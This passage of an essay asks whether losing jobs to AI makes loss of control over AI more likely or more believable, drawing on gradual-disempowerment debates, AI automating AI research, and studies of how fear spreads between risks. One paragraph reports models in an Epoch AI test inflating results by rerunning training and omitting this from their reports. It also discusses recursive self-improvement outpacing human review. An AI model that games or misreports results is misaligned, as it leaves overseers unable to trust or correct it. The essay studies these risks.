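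Even then, they need a prior reason to think capable AI is harder to control. A bus driver whose company has replaced its schedulers with AI may rightly conclude that AI is more capable than she had thought. But if she assumes that any AI does what its owner tells it, however capable it is, then her P(L | C) is no higher than her P(L | not C), and the schedulers' job losses give her no reason to fear loss of control.

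## Whether job loss is itself a step toward loss of control

In the worked example, layoffs were a sign of something else, like the farmer's gnawed sacks. A second reply to the argument about AI is that layoffs are more like the burning shed, a small harm that leads to the large one. If so, premise 3 is false, because job loss would be part of how people lose control.

The best-known case for this comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a conference paper on gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power:

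AI does most work better or more cheaply → employers and governments stop needing people → institutions stop serving people → people can no longer reverse this

### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff. When nurses strike, a hospital has to negotiate because it can't run without them. If machines did the nursing, even a year-long strike would hardly affect the hospital. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, thinks democracy spread for this kind of reason, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built richer economies and better armies.

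Politicians clearly don't respond to people only because the country needs their work. Pensioners have stopped working, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. But pensioners live in countries that still need most other adults to work, so we can learn little from their influence about a country that needs almost no workers.

The next claim is that AI removes the need for people. The layoffs of 2026 fall far short of that. If AI took half of all jobs, the other half of the workforce would still pay taxes and could still strike. People would lose most of their leverage only once AI could also replace the engineers, police officers and soldiers a government depends on.

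Kulveit and colleagues then argue that losses in one part of life cause losses in others. People without wages buy less, so companies care less about what they want. AI produces more of what people read and watch, and may persuade them that handing over decisions is sensible. Officials rely on AI to draft laws and carry them out. By the time people object, they may have nothing left to withhold that companies or officials need.

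### States that live off oil

A related argument, known as the *intelligence curse*, compares AI to oil. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of from taxing its people's work. Its rulers gain little by educating the population, and many such countries treat ordinary people badly. If governments got most of their income from AI companies, they would have the same reason to neglect their citizens. AI might even be worse than oil, because it won't run out and could eventually replace even the workers on oil rigs.

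Oil states have a more mixed record than this suggests. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe of Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which earned about as much per person from natural resources, a little over $8,000 a year. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money.

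Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they need it to stay in power, for instance because they fear revolt. That gives people some leverage even if nobody needs their work. People who expect an intelligence curse answer that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts hopeless. They may be right, but their argument then depends on AI strengthening the police as well as replacing workers.

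Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The country was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and this seems to matter elsewhere too. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

Norway shows that resource wealth doesn't have to corrupt a government, but it is weaker evidence about a world without work, because oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue. The government still needs Norwegians to teach and to pay income tax. No rich democracy has stopped needing its people, so nobody knows whether good institutions would survive if one did.

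### Votes, shares and monthly payments

Citizens without jobs could still vote for a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money, and that government could force the companies to pay. But a vote counts only if officials add up the ballots honestly and the police and army accept the result. Today people do these jobs, and they can refuse an order to ignore an election. If AI did them instead, whether the vote counted would depend on whose orders the AI followed.

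The researcher Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post of rough notes on the paper. Wages may disappear, but people will still own shares and land, and they can have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earn their own wages, governments can tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people. Davidson expects some people to end up far richer than others, but he expects people as a whole to keep some economic power.

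Kulveit replied beneath the post that everything would then depend on the government's willingness to protect property and collect the tax. Davidson asked why that would be a bigger problem than it is now, when property already depends entirely on the state. Someone else replied that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That answers Davidson's question well, because wages protect people against a government that breaks its promises, even if they never need that protection.

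A weaker argument in the same discussion was that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, so ordinary people could miss out on the new wealth. But a critic pointed out that the investment rules would exclude AI systems at least as firmly. The rules explain how rich people could pull ahead of poor people, but they don't explain how people could lose out to AI.

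Davidson also suggests a more secure form of payment, in which a government uses taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money that they must invest, and lets them spend only the returns. People's income would then no longer depend on a new decision every year. But a later government could still repeal the law, and people living on the returns could not strike in protest, because employers would no longer need their work. This is presumably why the 2026 tax proposal urges governments to act before they lose the incentive.

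### Would anyone stay in charge?

Davidson's main objection is that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. If AI follows instructions, it is hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, would lose control of it. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was likely to happen, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

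Kulveit disputes that a few dozen people control a state or a large company today. Leaders often serve the institution more than it serves them, and AI built to serve the institution could keep doing so while its leaders merely approved the results. Kulveit compares those leaders to the British king, in whose name officials still collect taxes that he can neither set nor spend. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was driven out. The commenter is right about the history, which looks more like a series of violent takeovers, but the king's present position does show that someone can keep an office long after losing its power.

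Another of the paper's authors thinks leaders might give up power knowingly. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and influence in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and anyone who refused could fall behind rivals who accepted. That is possible, but it assumes rivals can't agree to refuse together. Davidson, who also tried to build the best case for the paper, found that case more convincing than expected but still thought the risk it describes less worrying than AI that actively seeks power.

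Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it to describe AI that does roughly what its developers want, and argues that people could lose their influence even if AI met that standard. Davidson replied that such AI would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying, so they also disagree about the danger.

A laid-off translator has lost her influence whether power ends up with two hundred rich people or with nobody, so the difference may hardly matter to her. It matters to the argument about AI, because if those two hundred people can switch off every AI system, they still have control of AI.

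In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. These scenarios include feedback that makes things worse, such as lost income leading to lost political influence, but none that slows the process down. In reality people organise and fight back, and some of what they do will change how companies use AI. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which society gradually reaches disaster without a struggle. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and its timing matters. A general strike against automation would be powerful while companies still needed most workers, and nearly useless afterwards. Davidson draws some comfort from the slow pace because people could study the problem as it developed, but that is reassuring only if they notice it while they still have leverage.

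### Losing influence and losing the ability to correct AI

The dispute over premise 3 is partly about words, because "loss of control" can mean either that people lose influence over their society or that they lose the ability to correct or stop a misaligned AI system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "gradual loss of control" for a path on which AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford to live. No single AI system is to blame on that path, and none has to resist being switched off.

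Each kind of loss can happen without the other. Suppose AI owned by a few hundred people does all the work in a country and obeys them perfectly. Everyone else receives a generous monthly payment but can't change any law. Nearly everyone has lost influence over society, although the owners can correct the AI whenever they like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for this when it describes people who stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any say in where civilisation is going. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence; dependence on AI alone is not enough.

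The research model that nobody could remove is the opposite case, because elections would go ahead and people would keep their jobs.

Enough job loss would cause a catastrophic loss of human influence. Each layoff takes away a worker's wage and her power to strike, and enough layoffs across enough kinds of work would take both from almost everybody. The harm wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of layoffs, because the last workers a government can't replace may hold a great deal of power.

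The removal test shows that people lose their influence because nobody needs their work, which most of them would discover by being laid off. If AI could not replace people, they would keep both their jobs and their leverage. A law that forced employers to keep staff they no longer needed would protect only the jobs, since a strike by people with nothing to do would harm nobody.

The evidence test is less favourable. A layoff can show the translator that an employer no longer needs someone, but that early step in the argument was already the easiest to believe. The layoff doesn't show that a government will neglect people once it no longer needs them, and Norway and Oman give reasons to doubt that it always will.

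Job loss is less closely connected to losing the ability to correct misaligned AI. Replacing staff can give AI more access and leave nobody who can take over from it, as at the electricity company. Competition can also push companies to use AI they don't fully trust. If one bank cuts costs with a system that sometimes hides its mistakes, a rival that waits for a better system may lose customers.

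If people lose their jobs, misaligned AI could also become more dangerous to them. In the discussion of Davidson's post, a commenter argued that even badly misaligned systems might do limited damage while they still needed human workers. One of the paper's authors agreed, and compared such systems to bad governments, most of which have not starved or killed a large share of their citizens. The comparison is rough, because bad governments consist of people and have sometimes killed millions, but it gives people who worry about misalignment a good reason to care about jobs.

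Still, none of this gives an AI system an aim that nobody intended. So Premise 3 is wrong about loss of influence but largely right about losing the ability to correct AI.

### When AI does the work of AI researchers

For one small profession, job loss could lead more directly to loss of control. AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. If it eventually did all of the work, each system could design the next, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. Loss of control could then come about like this:

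AI does the work of AI researchers → each system helps to build the next → new systems arrive faster than people can check them → people miss an unintended aim, and later systems inherit it → loss of control

AI researchers both build AI systems and check them. If a company hands the work of building to AI, its staff may not be able to check the systems as fast as the AI builds them.

This has started to happen with code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its products and tools. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company warns that this overstates the real gain. Human review of the code has become a bottleneck. Anthropic has added an AI reviewer, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its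 chatbot's website. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool is useful, but about two-thirds of them would still have got through.

OpenAI's researchers also give AI a large share of their work. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August they were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of their own. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

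More recent figures from OpenAI are also mixed. Agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*).

The big question is whether AI can also decide what to investigate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. In November 2025 its best model made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer one did so 64% of the time. This comparison favored the models because it used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

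AI did badly in a harder test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two leading models tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours on the specialised chips used to train AI. The better model's method achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for how slow it was, and the other model's achieved none. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its results. The test covered only one invention, and the 15% may soon be out of date because progress has been fast.

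Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until luck produced a higher score. One wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report barely mentioned the repeats, and the other model's report left them out. AI that exaggerates its results is a poor replacement for a researcher. A company that replaces its researchers with such AI anyway is also a reason to worry, because it may lose the people who could discover the exaggeration, as people did here.

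Some of the people building these systems expect full automation soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028, as quoted by Lermen (2026). AI companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, so their forecasts call for some caution. But they gain less by admitting that they may not be able to control the result. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks companies may have to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026).

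Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could grow as these models build their successors, until people no longer understand it and lose control. But faster research does not by itself produce misalignment. Anthropic also considers it possible that the models would solve the problem, and OpenAI hopes to use automated researchers for safety work. The outcome depends on whether people can tell good safety research from research that only looks good, and the models in Epoch AI's test made that harder.

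People could lose control of AI without any job losses outside the AI companies, even among translators and claims handlers. Anthropic expects that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how factories or markets work. The AI companies' own researchers could keep their jobs too. If they approve code they no longer have time to read, their company has lost its check on the AI.

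For AI researchers, however, the small harm and the catastrophe come about in much the same way. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is a personal loss for someone who used to understand the work. If everyone in a laboratory lost that understanding, nobody there could check what its AI was building. Very few people have jobs where they could experience this loss.

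## Whether fear spreads between risks with different causes

A translator who has just been laid off may be frightened, and her fear could change how likely other dangers seem to her, whether or not the layoff is evidence about them. Psychologists have three hypotheses about the effect of such fear, and they make different predictions.

Suppose a man's neighbour dies in a house fire started by old wiring. Under the first hypothesis, which psychologists call *affect generalization*, his bad feeling about the fire spreads to his judgments of unrelated risks, so he now thinks cancer and burglary are more common too. Under the second, fear spreads only where people see a causal link, so he worries more about his own house, which has the same wiring, but no more about cancer than before. Under the third, called the *finite pool of worry*, people can only worry so much, so he worries more about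 the wiring and less about cancer.

The argument about AI holds only if the second hypothesis is roughly right. If fear spreads regardless of cause, it doesn't matter that job loss and loss of control come about in different ways. If worrying about one risk makes people worry less about others, fear for jobs won't make loss of control more believable, but not because the mechanisms differ, and fear of skin cancer should have made people worry less about plankton.

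### One death and many risks

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky set out to measure how far fear spreads in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). In their first experiment, with 72 subjects, some people read a newspaper-style story about one person's death, and everybody estimated how many people die each year from a range of causes. Johnson and Tversky had three possible patterns in mind. If the story was about leukaemia, then:

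- in a *local* pattern, only the estimate for leukaemia would rise;
- in a *gradient* pattern, leukaemia would rise most, other cancers somewhat less, and accidents hardly at all;
- in a *global* pattern, everything would rise, however little it had to do with leukaemia.

Readers of a story about a death gave estimates that were 74% higher overall. The researchers had expected a larger rise for risks that resembled the one in the story, but the rise was no larger for those than for other risks.

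In later experiments, a sad story in which nobody died also raised people's estimates of many risks, and a happy story lowered them by a comparable amount. Mood must have caused these changes, because a happy story contains no information about how many people drown, whereas a story about a leukaemia patient might conceivably teach a reader something about leukaemia.

The experiments show that fear can spread between risks without a causal link. This counts against the view that fear needs a shared mechanism to spread, but less than it seems to, because the stories gave readers no causal link to use. One person's death from leukaemia is not a sign that anything is causing more leukaemia, let alone more of some related disease. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when people see a link.

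During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Lee, Schwarz and colleagues got a similar result outside the laboratory (*Sneezing in Times of a Flu Pandemic*, 2010). They had people walk past an actor who either sneezed or did not. In the first experiment, 50 students, according to LiveScience's *A Simple Sneeze Raises Fear of Death*, then rated the chances of various misfortunes from 0 to 100. Those who had passed a sneezing actor gave ratings 13.7 points higher on average. The increase did not depend on whether the misfortune was related to flu, or even to health.

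In the second experiment, the experimenter asked passers-by in shopping malls and business districts in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to answer a one-minute survey. One question was whether the government should spend $1.3 billion on flu vaccine or on green jobs. The share choosing the vaccine was 16.7% without the sneeze and 47.8% with it. That part of the result fits the second hypothesis just as well, since a sneeze is obviously connected with flu. Fewer than eighty people took part, so the percentages are rough.

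Norbert Schwarz, one of the psychologists, said in the University of Michigan's *Public sneezes, private fears* that people had no idea the sneeze had influenced them. That makes it harder to apply the result to layoffs. Someone who feels uneasy without knowing why may take the feeling as information about the world, but a translator who has just lost her main client knows why she feels terrible and may not read anything more into it.

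Few people know how many Americans die of leukaemia, so their guesses are easy to change. Someone who has decided that loss of control is science fiction has a firmer opinion and may be less easily influenced. If the sceptical forecasters who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12% raised their estimate by the same 74%, it would still be only 0.21%. The subjects also gave their answers within minutes, whereas fear of losing a job can last for months. That might make its influence more lasting, or give people time to get used to it.

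### Afraid or angry

A person who loses work to AI may be more angry than afraid, and the two feelings have opposite effects on judgments of risk. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and angry people made optimistic ones. Lerner and three colleagues tested this on 973 Americans shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, using news stories and a writing task to make some of them more afraid and others more angry. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports that the frightened group thought further harm more likely and the angry group thought it less likely.

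The usual explanation is that fearful people feel uncertain and helpless, whereas angry people feel that somebody is to blame and that something can be done. If affect generalization were the only process involved, an illustrator's anger at the company that trained a model on her drawings should make loss of control over AI seem less likely to her.

David DeSteno and colleagues further complicated the global pattern in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (2000). They found that sad people overestimated how often sad things happen, and angry people overestimated how often infuriating things happen. So a feeling may spread more between risks that evoke it than between risks that share a cause. Job loss and loss of control could then be connected because both make people feel powerless, which has nothing to do with how AI works. To that extent the finding helps the critics of the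 argument, although feeling powerless about AI would presumably also make a tax audit or a long illness seem more likely.

### Floods that people blame on climate change

In the winter of 2013 to 2014, a series of storms flooded large parts of England and Wales. The prime minister, David Cameron, said he suspected a connection with climate change, and researchers later found in simulations that warming had made such heavy rain in southern England more likely. Many of the people whose homes had flooded agreed with him. Others blamed bad luck or the way the rivers had been managed.

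*Subjective attribution* is a person's belief that a larger threat caused an event they lived through. In *Attribution matters*, Ogunbode, Demski and colleagues (2019) used interviews with 1,997 people to test whether this belief affects the link between experiencing floods and seeing climate change as a threat. Among people who strongly blamed climate change for the floods, each step up in flood experience went with a 0.45 rise in perceived threat. Among those least inclined to blame it, the rise was 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero.

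The second hypothesis predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Being flooded is distressing whatever the cause, so if distress alone made other threats seem larger, climate change should have seemed more threatening to everyone who had been flooded.

*Experience of extreme weather affects climate change mitigation and adaptation responses* (Demski, Capstick and colleagues, 2016), an earlier analysis of the same floods, examined what the experience had changed. It compared 162 people whose property the water had reached or threatened with 975 people from a national sample whose property was unaffected. Interviewers asked about climate change before mentioning floods, so that thoughts of flooding would not influence the answers. They also asked about specific physical events, such as water in the garden or sandbags at the door, because people who are worried about the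 climate may be more likely to say that they have "experienced" extreme weather.

| Question (1 to 5) | Flooded | Not flooded |
|---|---|---|
| My area is more at risk from climate change than most of Britain | 3.40 | 2.32 |
| Climate change threatens me and my family | 3.08 | 2.73 |
| Climate change threatens the UK | 3.37 | 3.17 |
| Climate change threatens people in developing countries | 3.84 | 3.77 |
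| I worry about climate change from day to day | 2.44 | 2.29 |

Only the first two differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. Being flooded made people expect more harm to themselves and their own area, which makes sense because places that flood once tend to flood again. It had little effect on how much danger they saw to the country or the wider world. If layoffs work in the same way, a translator who loses her clients to AI will expect AI to do more harm to her and her friends, but she won't change her mind much about whether humanity could lose control of it.

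Still, people who had been flooded were slightly more inclined to find out how to cope with heatwaves, and their distress about the floods partly explained this. Floods and heatwaves have little in common except that climate change makes both more likely. The distress may have spread from one risk to the other, which would be affect generalization, or people may have reasoned that the two risks share a cause. A question about a risk unrelated to climate change, such as burglary, would have helped distinguish these explanations, but nobody asked one.

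### Which comes first, the belief or the flood?

Ogunbode and colleagues' result is hard to interpret, for a reason Demski and colleagues had already pointed out about this kind of question. People who were worried about climate change before the storm are more likely to blame it for the flooding, so their answers about what caused the flood partly reflect what they already believed. The result may mean that fear of a flood spreads to climate change when people see a causal link between the two. It may also mean that a flood increases worry about climate change only among people who were already somewhat worried.

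Both readings give the argument about AI some support, but they differ on whom an explanation would persuade. If the link itself matters, explaining how layoffs are connected to loss of control could change people's minds, whereas if prior belief matters, the explanation would mostly convince people who already believed in the risk. The second reading resembles the worked example about job loss as evidence, in which mass layoffs raised belief in loss of control much more for somebody who already worried about misalignment than for a sceptic.

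To tell whether a disaster changes people's views about its cause or they held those views already, researchers have to ask the same people before and after. *Subjective attribution, experiences, behaviors, and climate policy support during increasingly risky storms* (2026) reports on 3,513 people whom researchers followed through one of three American storms: Hurricane Henri in 2021, Hurricane Ian in 2022 and a band of very heavy rain that hit Southern California in 2024. Going through a storm did not, on average, change how far people attributed it to climate change. Their views seem mostly to have formed beforehand. A steady average can hide opposite changes, for instance if the storm persuaded some people and irritated others, but it rules out the simple explanation that living through a disaster convinces people of its link to climate change.

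Among people who had the worst experiences in the storms, blaming climate change was more closely linked to taking some kinds of climate action. So experience seems to have made people more likely to act on a belief they already held. This fits the evidence from the British floods well.

### Sixty-eight countries

The largest study of attribution, *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025), partly supports the second hypothesis and partly contradicts it. It used a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, who said how much they thought climate change had worsened six kinds of extreme weather in their country and how much they supported five climate policies, from protecting forests to taxing fuel. The researchers combined the answers with estimates of the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds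 of extreme weather over recent decades.

For all seven kinds of extreme weather studied, people who blamed climate change for the weather supported climate policy more. Exposure to the weather itself made no measurable difference for five of the seven. Support was somewhat higher in countries with more wildfires and somewhat lower in countries with more heavy rain, but both differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for land area and how widely people in each country believed in climate change.

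This agrees with the British result that the flood matters less than what people think caused it. But under the second hypothesis, exposure should matter most to people who see the link, and that was true of heatwaves and tropical cyclones but not of floods, droughts and wildfires. For those three, exposure went with more support mainly among people who did *not* blame climate change. People who did blame it supported the policies whether or not their country flooded much.

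The researchers suggest that people can act directly against floods, droughts and wildfires, with flood walls, irrigation and controlled burning, and may prefer that to cutting emissions. As with Hodel's hats and sunglasses, a personal harm would then lead people to a remedy that doesn't reduce the larger threat. This suggestion doesn't explain why the people who blamed climate change least would respond most. A simpler explanation is that people who were already convinced were near the top of the scale, so their scores couldn't rise much.

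I would not abandon the second hypothesis over this, because the study is a poor test of it.

The study measured exposure by country, so someone who lives on a hilltop counts as exposed to floods if enough people in their country live beside rivers. Nearly 72,000 people took part, but the models estimate the effect of exposure by comparing only 65 countries. The study also measured support for policy, whereas Ogunbode and colleagues asked individuals how threatened they felt, which is much closer to measuring credibility. The researchers note that the causation may be reversed, since people who support climate policy may be quicker to attribute the weather to climate change.

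### When one worry pushes out another

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the finite pool of worry in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If people can only worry so much, a war or a recession should make them worry less about the environment even though it is no better. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the early tests. Argentine farmers who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics. After the earthquake and nuclear accident of 2011, Japanese people worried more about some dangers and less about others.

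The recession that began in 2008 is the test closest to job loss, since it made many people afraid for their jobs. Studies in Britain and the United States found that concern about climate change fell as the economy got worse. The British work is especially relevant because it described people doubting the problem as well as paying less attention to it. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) quotes that work's description of concern giving way to "doubt about the reality or severity of the issue".

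A limited capacity for worry doesn't clearly explain why anyone would doubt climate science. Someone could be too busy looking for work to think about glaciers and still believe that they are melting. A likelier explanation is that climate policy costs money, so people who are afraid for their jobs have a reason to hope that it is unnecessary. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because strict limits on AI would probably protect the income of, for example, a translator. If she believes what suits her, she should be more willing than most people to believe that AI is dangerous.

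In November 2009, in the middle of the slump, hackers published emails stolen from climate scientists, and sceptics used them to accuse the scientists of dishonesty. National surveys taken a year or two apart can't easily separate the effect of the emails from the effect of unemployment.

### What the pandemic did to other worries

COVID-19 was a better test because it arrived suddenly and frightened almost everybody. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not fall. The researchers, who included Weber, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found little sign of the finite pool of worry that she had hypothesized.

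The result for belief was much the same in Britain. Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and the same people again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They were, if anything, very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Their ratings of how serious it was fell on only one of four questions, the one about "you and your family", and by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The share of British tweets that mentioned the climate dropped by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. The American polls on nuclear war show the same split between salience and credibility, since attention collapsed after 1963 but the expectation of war did not.

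A panel like this can show that belief held steady, but not exactly why. The fourteen months between the surveys also included school strikes and Australian wildfires, which might have cancelled out an effect of the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because hardly any of their respondents had taken part in the protests, and those who had heard about these events had not changed their views more than others. They think climate change may have become a permanent part of people's pool of worry. Loss of control over AI has had much less time to become part of it, so a shock might change belief in that risk more, in either direction.

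Other studies of the pandemic have conflicting results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention a small fall in climate concern in Norway and a rise in several other European countries. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* notes that survey evidence seems to support a limit on attention rather than on worry. Tweets are a better measure of what people are thinking about than of what they believe.

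People may also set a worry aside on purpose, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls rational prioritization. A man with a feverish child can decide to think about air pollution next month without having exhausted his capacity to worry. For the translator, this is the most natural reason to stop reading about runaway AI. She has rent to pay, and she can stop reading without changing her opinion of the danger.

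### Did worry about COVID-19 spread?

Sisco and colleagues went further in a poster on an early version of their study, writing that "worry begets worry". When a person became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to worry more about climate change too. This looks like affect generalization. Some of it may come from links that people saw between the two threats, since *Credible Threat* found that people regarded the coronavirus and climate change as similar in many ways. But Sisco and colleagues found that seeing the threats as related did not fully explain the connection.

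The detailed figures published with the early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, come from a survey of 5,059 Americans. Worry about COVID-19 was strongly associated with worry about climate change (a coefficient of 0.49), weakly with worry about the economy (0.17), and not at all with worry about illegal immigration (0.01). None of the hypotheses predicts this pattern. If fear spread to all other risks, worry about COVID-19 should also have been associated with worry about immigration. If fear spread from a risk to its effects, the association with the economy should have been the strongest, because the pandemic was closing restaurants and factories at the time.

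Perhaps some people worry about both COVID-19 and climate change because they trust scientists, who warned about both. The researchers controlled for party and ideology, but these are not the same as trust in science. A correlation between two worries in a single survey cannot rule out this explanation.

The daily number of cases is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on anyone's temperament. When cases rose, people in the study's six cities worried considerably more about jobs and the economy, and very slightly more about climate change. The poster also lists terrorism among the worries that increased, but in the table that change is too small to distinguish from zero. These results are close to what the second hypothesis predicts, because fear of the virus spread to the things the virus was damaging and hardly at all to other risks.

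### A war and the weather

Błaszczyk and Dyczek tested for a finite pool of worry where it should be easiest to detect. In autumn 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 people in Ukraine and asked how much the war had changed their lives and how worried they were about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years. People who said the war had changed their lives most had 2.35 times the odds of high concern about the weather compared with those least affected.

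The difference looks smaller in percentages than as an odds ratio. Of the people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least and 40% of those in between. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only a shattering experience makes people more alert to other dangers. But people who choose the top of one scale may also tend to choose the top of the next. The researchers surveyed everyone only once and had no answers from before the war, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

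Another, more practical explanation is that the war made some Ukrainians more vulnerable to bad weather. A family whose windows have been blown out has good reason to fear a storm, whether or not the war changed their general sense of danger. Losing a job might have a similar effect, because a person without savings or an employer has less protection from almost any disaster and can reasonably fear it more without thinking it more likely.

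The study does count against a strict version of the finite pool of worry, in which a great fear always reduces other fears. But findings are still mixed, even on war. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

### What this predicts for fear of job loss

Asking a frightened worker about a danger unrelated to AI, such as a house fire, helps tell the hypotheses apart.

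| | Loss of control | House fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear spreads regardless of cause** | Seems more likely | Seems more likely, by about as much |
| **Fear follows a perceived link** | Seems more likely, but only to people who connect it with job loss | No change |
| **Worries crowd each other out** | Gets less attention, and perhaps less belief | Gets less attention, and perhaps less belief |

More than one row can be true at once. A translator could think about loss of control less often because she is busy looking for work, and still find it slightly more plausible than before. The pandemic studies suggest that such mixtures are common.

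The effect in the first row is probably real but modest. Experiments have shown that a mood can change people's estimates of risk, which surveys can't show, but they measured the change immediately and mostly for risks on which people had no firm opinion. The effect would also give campaigners little that is specific to AI, because a frightening story about a shipwreck should raise estimates of AI risk nearly as much as one about layoffs. And if job loss mostly makes people angry, it could lower those estimates instead.

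The evidence for the second row is the most consistent, though much of it comes from people who already believed in the larger threat. Applying it to AI takes some care, because the flooded householders needed to make only one connection, between the flood and climate change, which was itself the larger threat. A claims handler who blames AI for her dismissal has connected it with systems that did what their owners wanted. To get from there to loss of control, she has to make a second connection, between those systems and ones that people can't correct.

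Someone who loses her job to AI may connect the layoff with loss of control over AI, even if the two have different causes. If she thinks of AI as one thing that is steadily taking over, she may see them as two stages of the same event, much as people who blamed the ozone hole for global warming thought that one hole caused both warming and skin cancer. Staff who wrongly believe that AI cost them their jobs also connect AI with the layoff.

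For the third row, the pandemic and the nuclear polls both show that a pressing fear can take attention away from a distant one while belief stays about the same. The recession is the exception, but the self-interest that probably helped to produce doubt about the climate favours belief in the case of AI. Campaigners who talk only about jobs are therefore more likely to make people think less about loss of control than to make them believe in it less.

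Finding both AI fears in the same people in a survey is not enough to distinguish between the first two rows, because anxious people worry about most things and people who distrust technology companies may worry about everything those companies make. To tell the rows apart, researchers would also have to ask about the house fire, and survey the same people again after some of them had lost their jobs.

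## What surveys and experiments show about the two AI fears

People who worry about AI taking jobs also tend to worry about losing control of AI. It is much less clear why the two fears go together, because most surveys collected answers from each person only once and most experiments did not test this.

### Worries that rise and fall together

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about sixteen possible effects of AI. One effect was the large-scale replacement of human labour. Two others were close to loss of control. One of these was *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at everything and gains the power to shape civilisation, and the other was people ceding more and more control to AI, which resembles the passive kind of loss of control.

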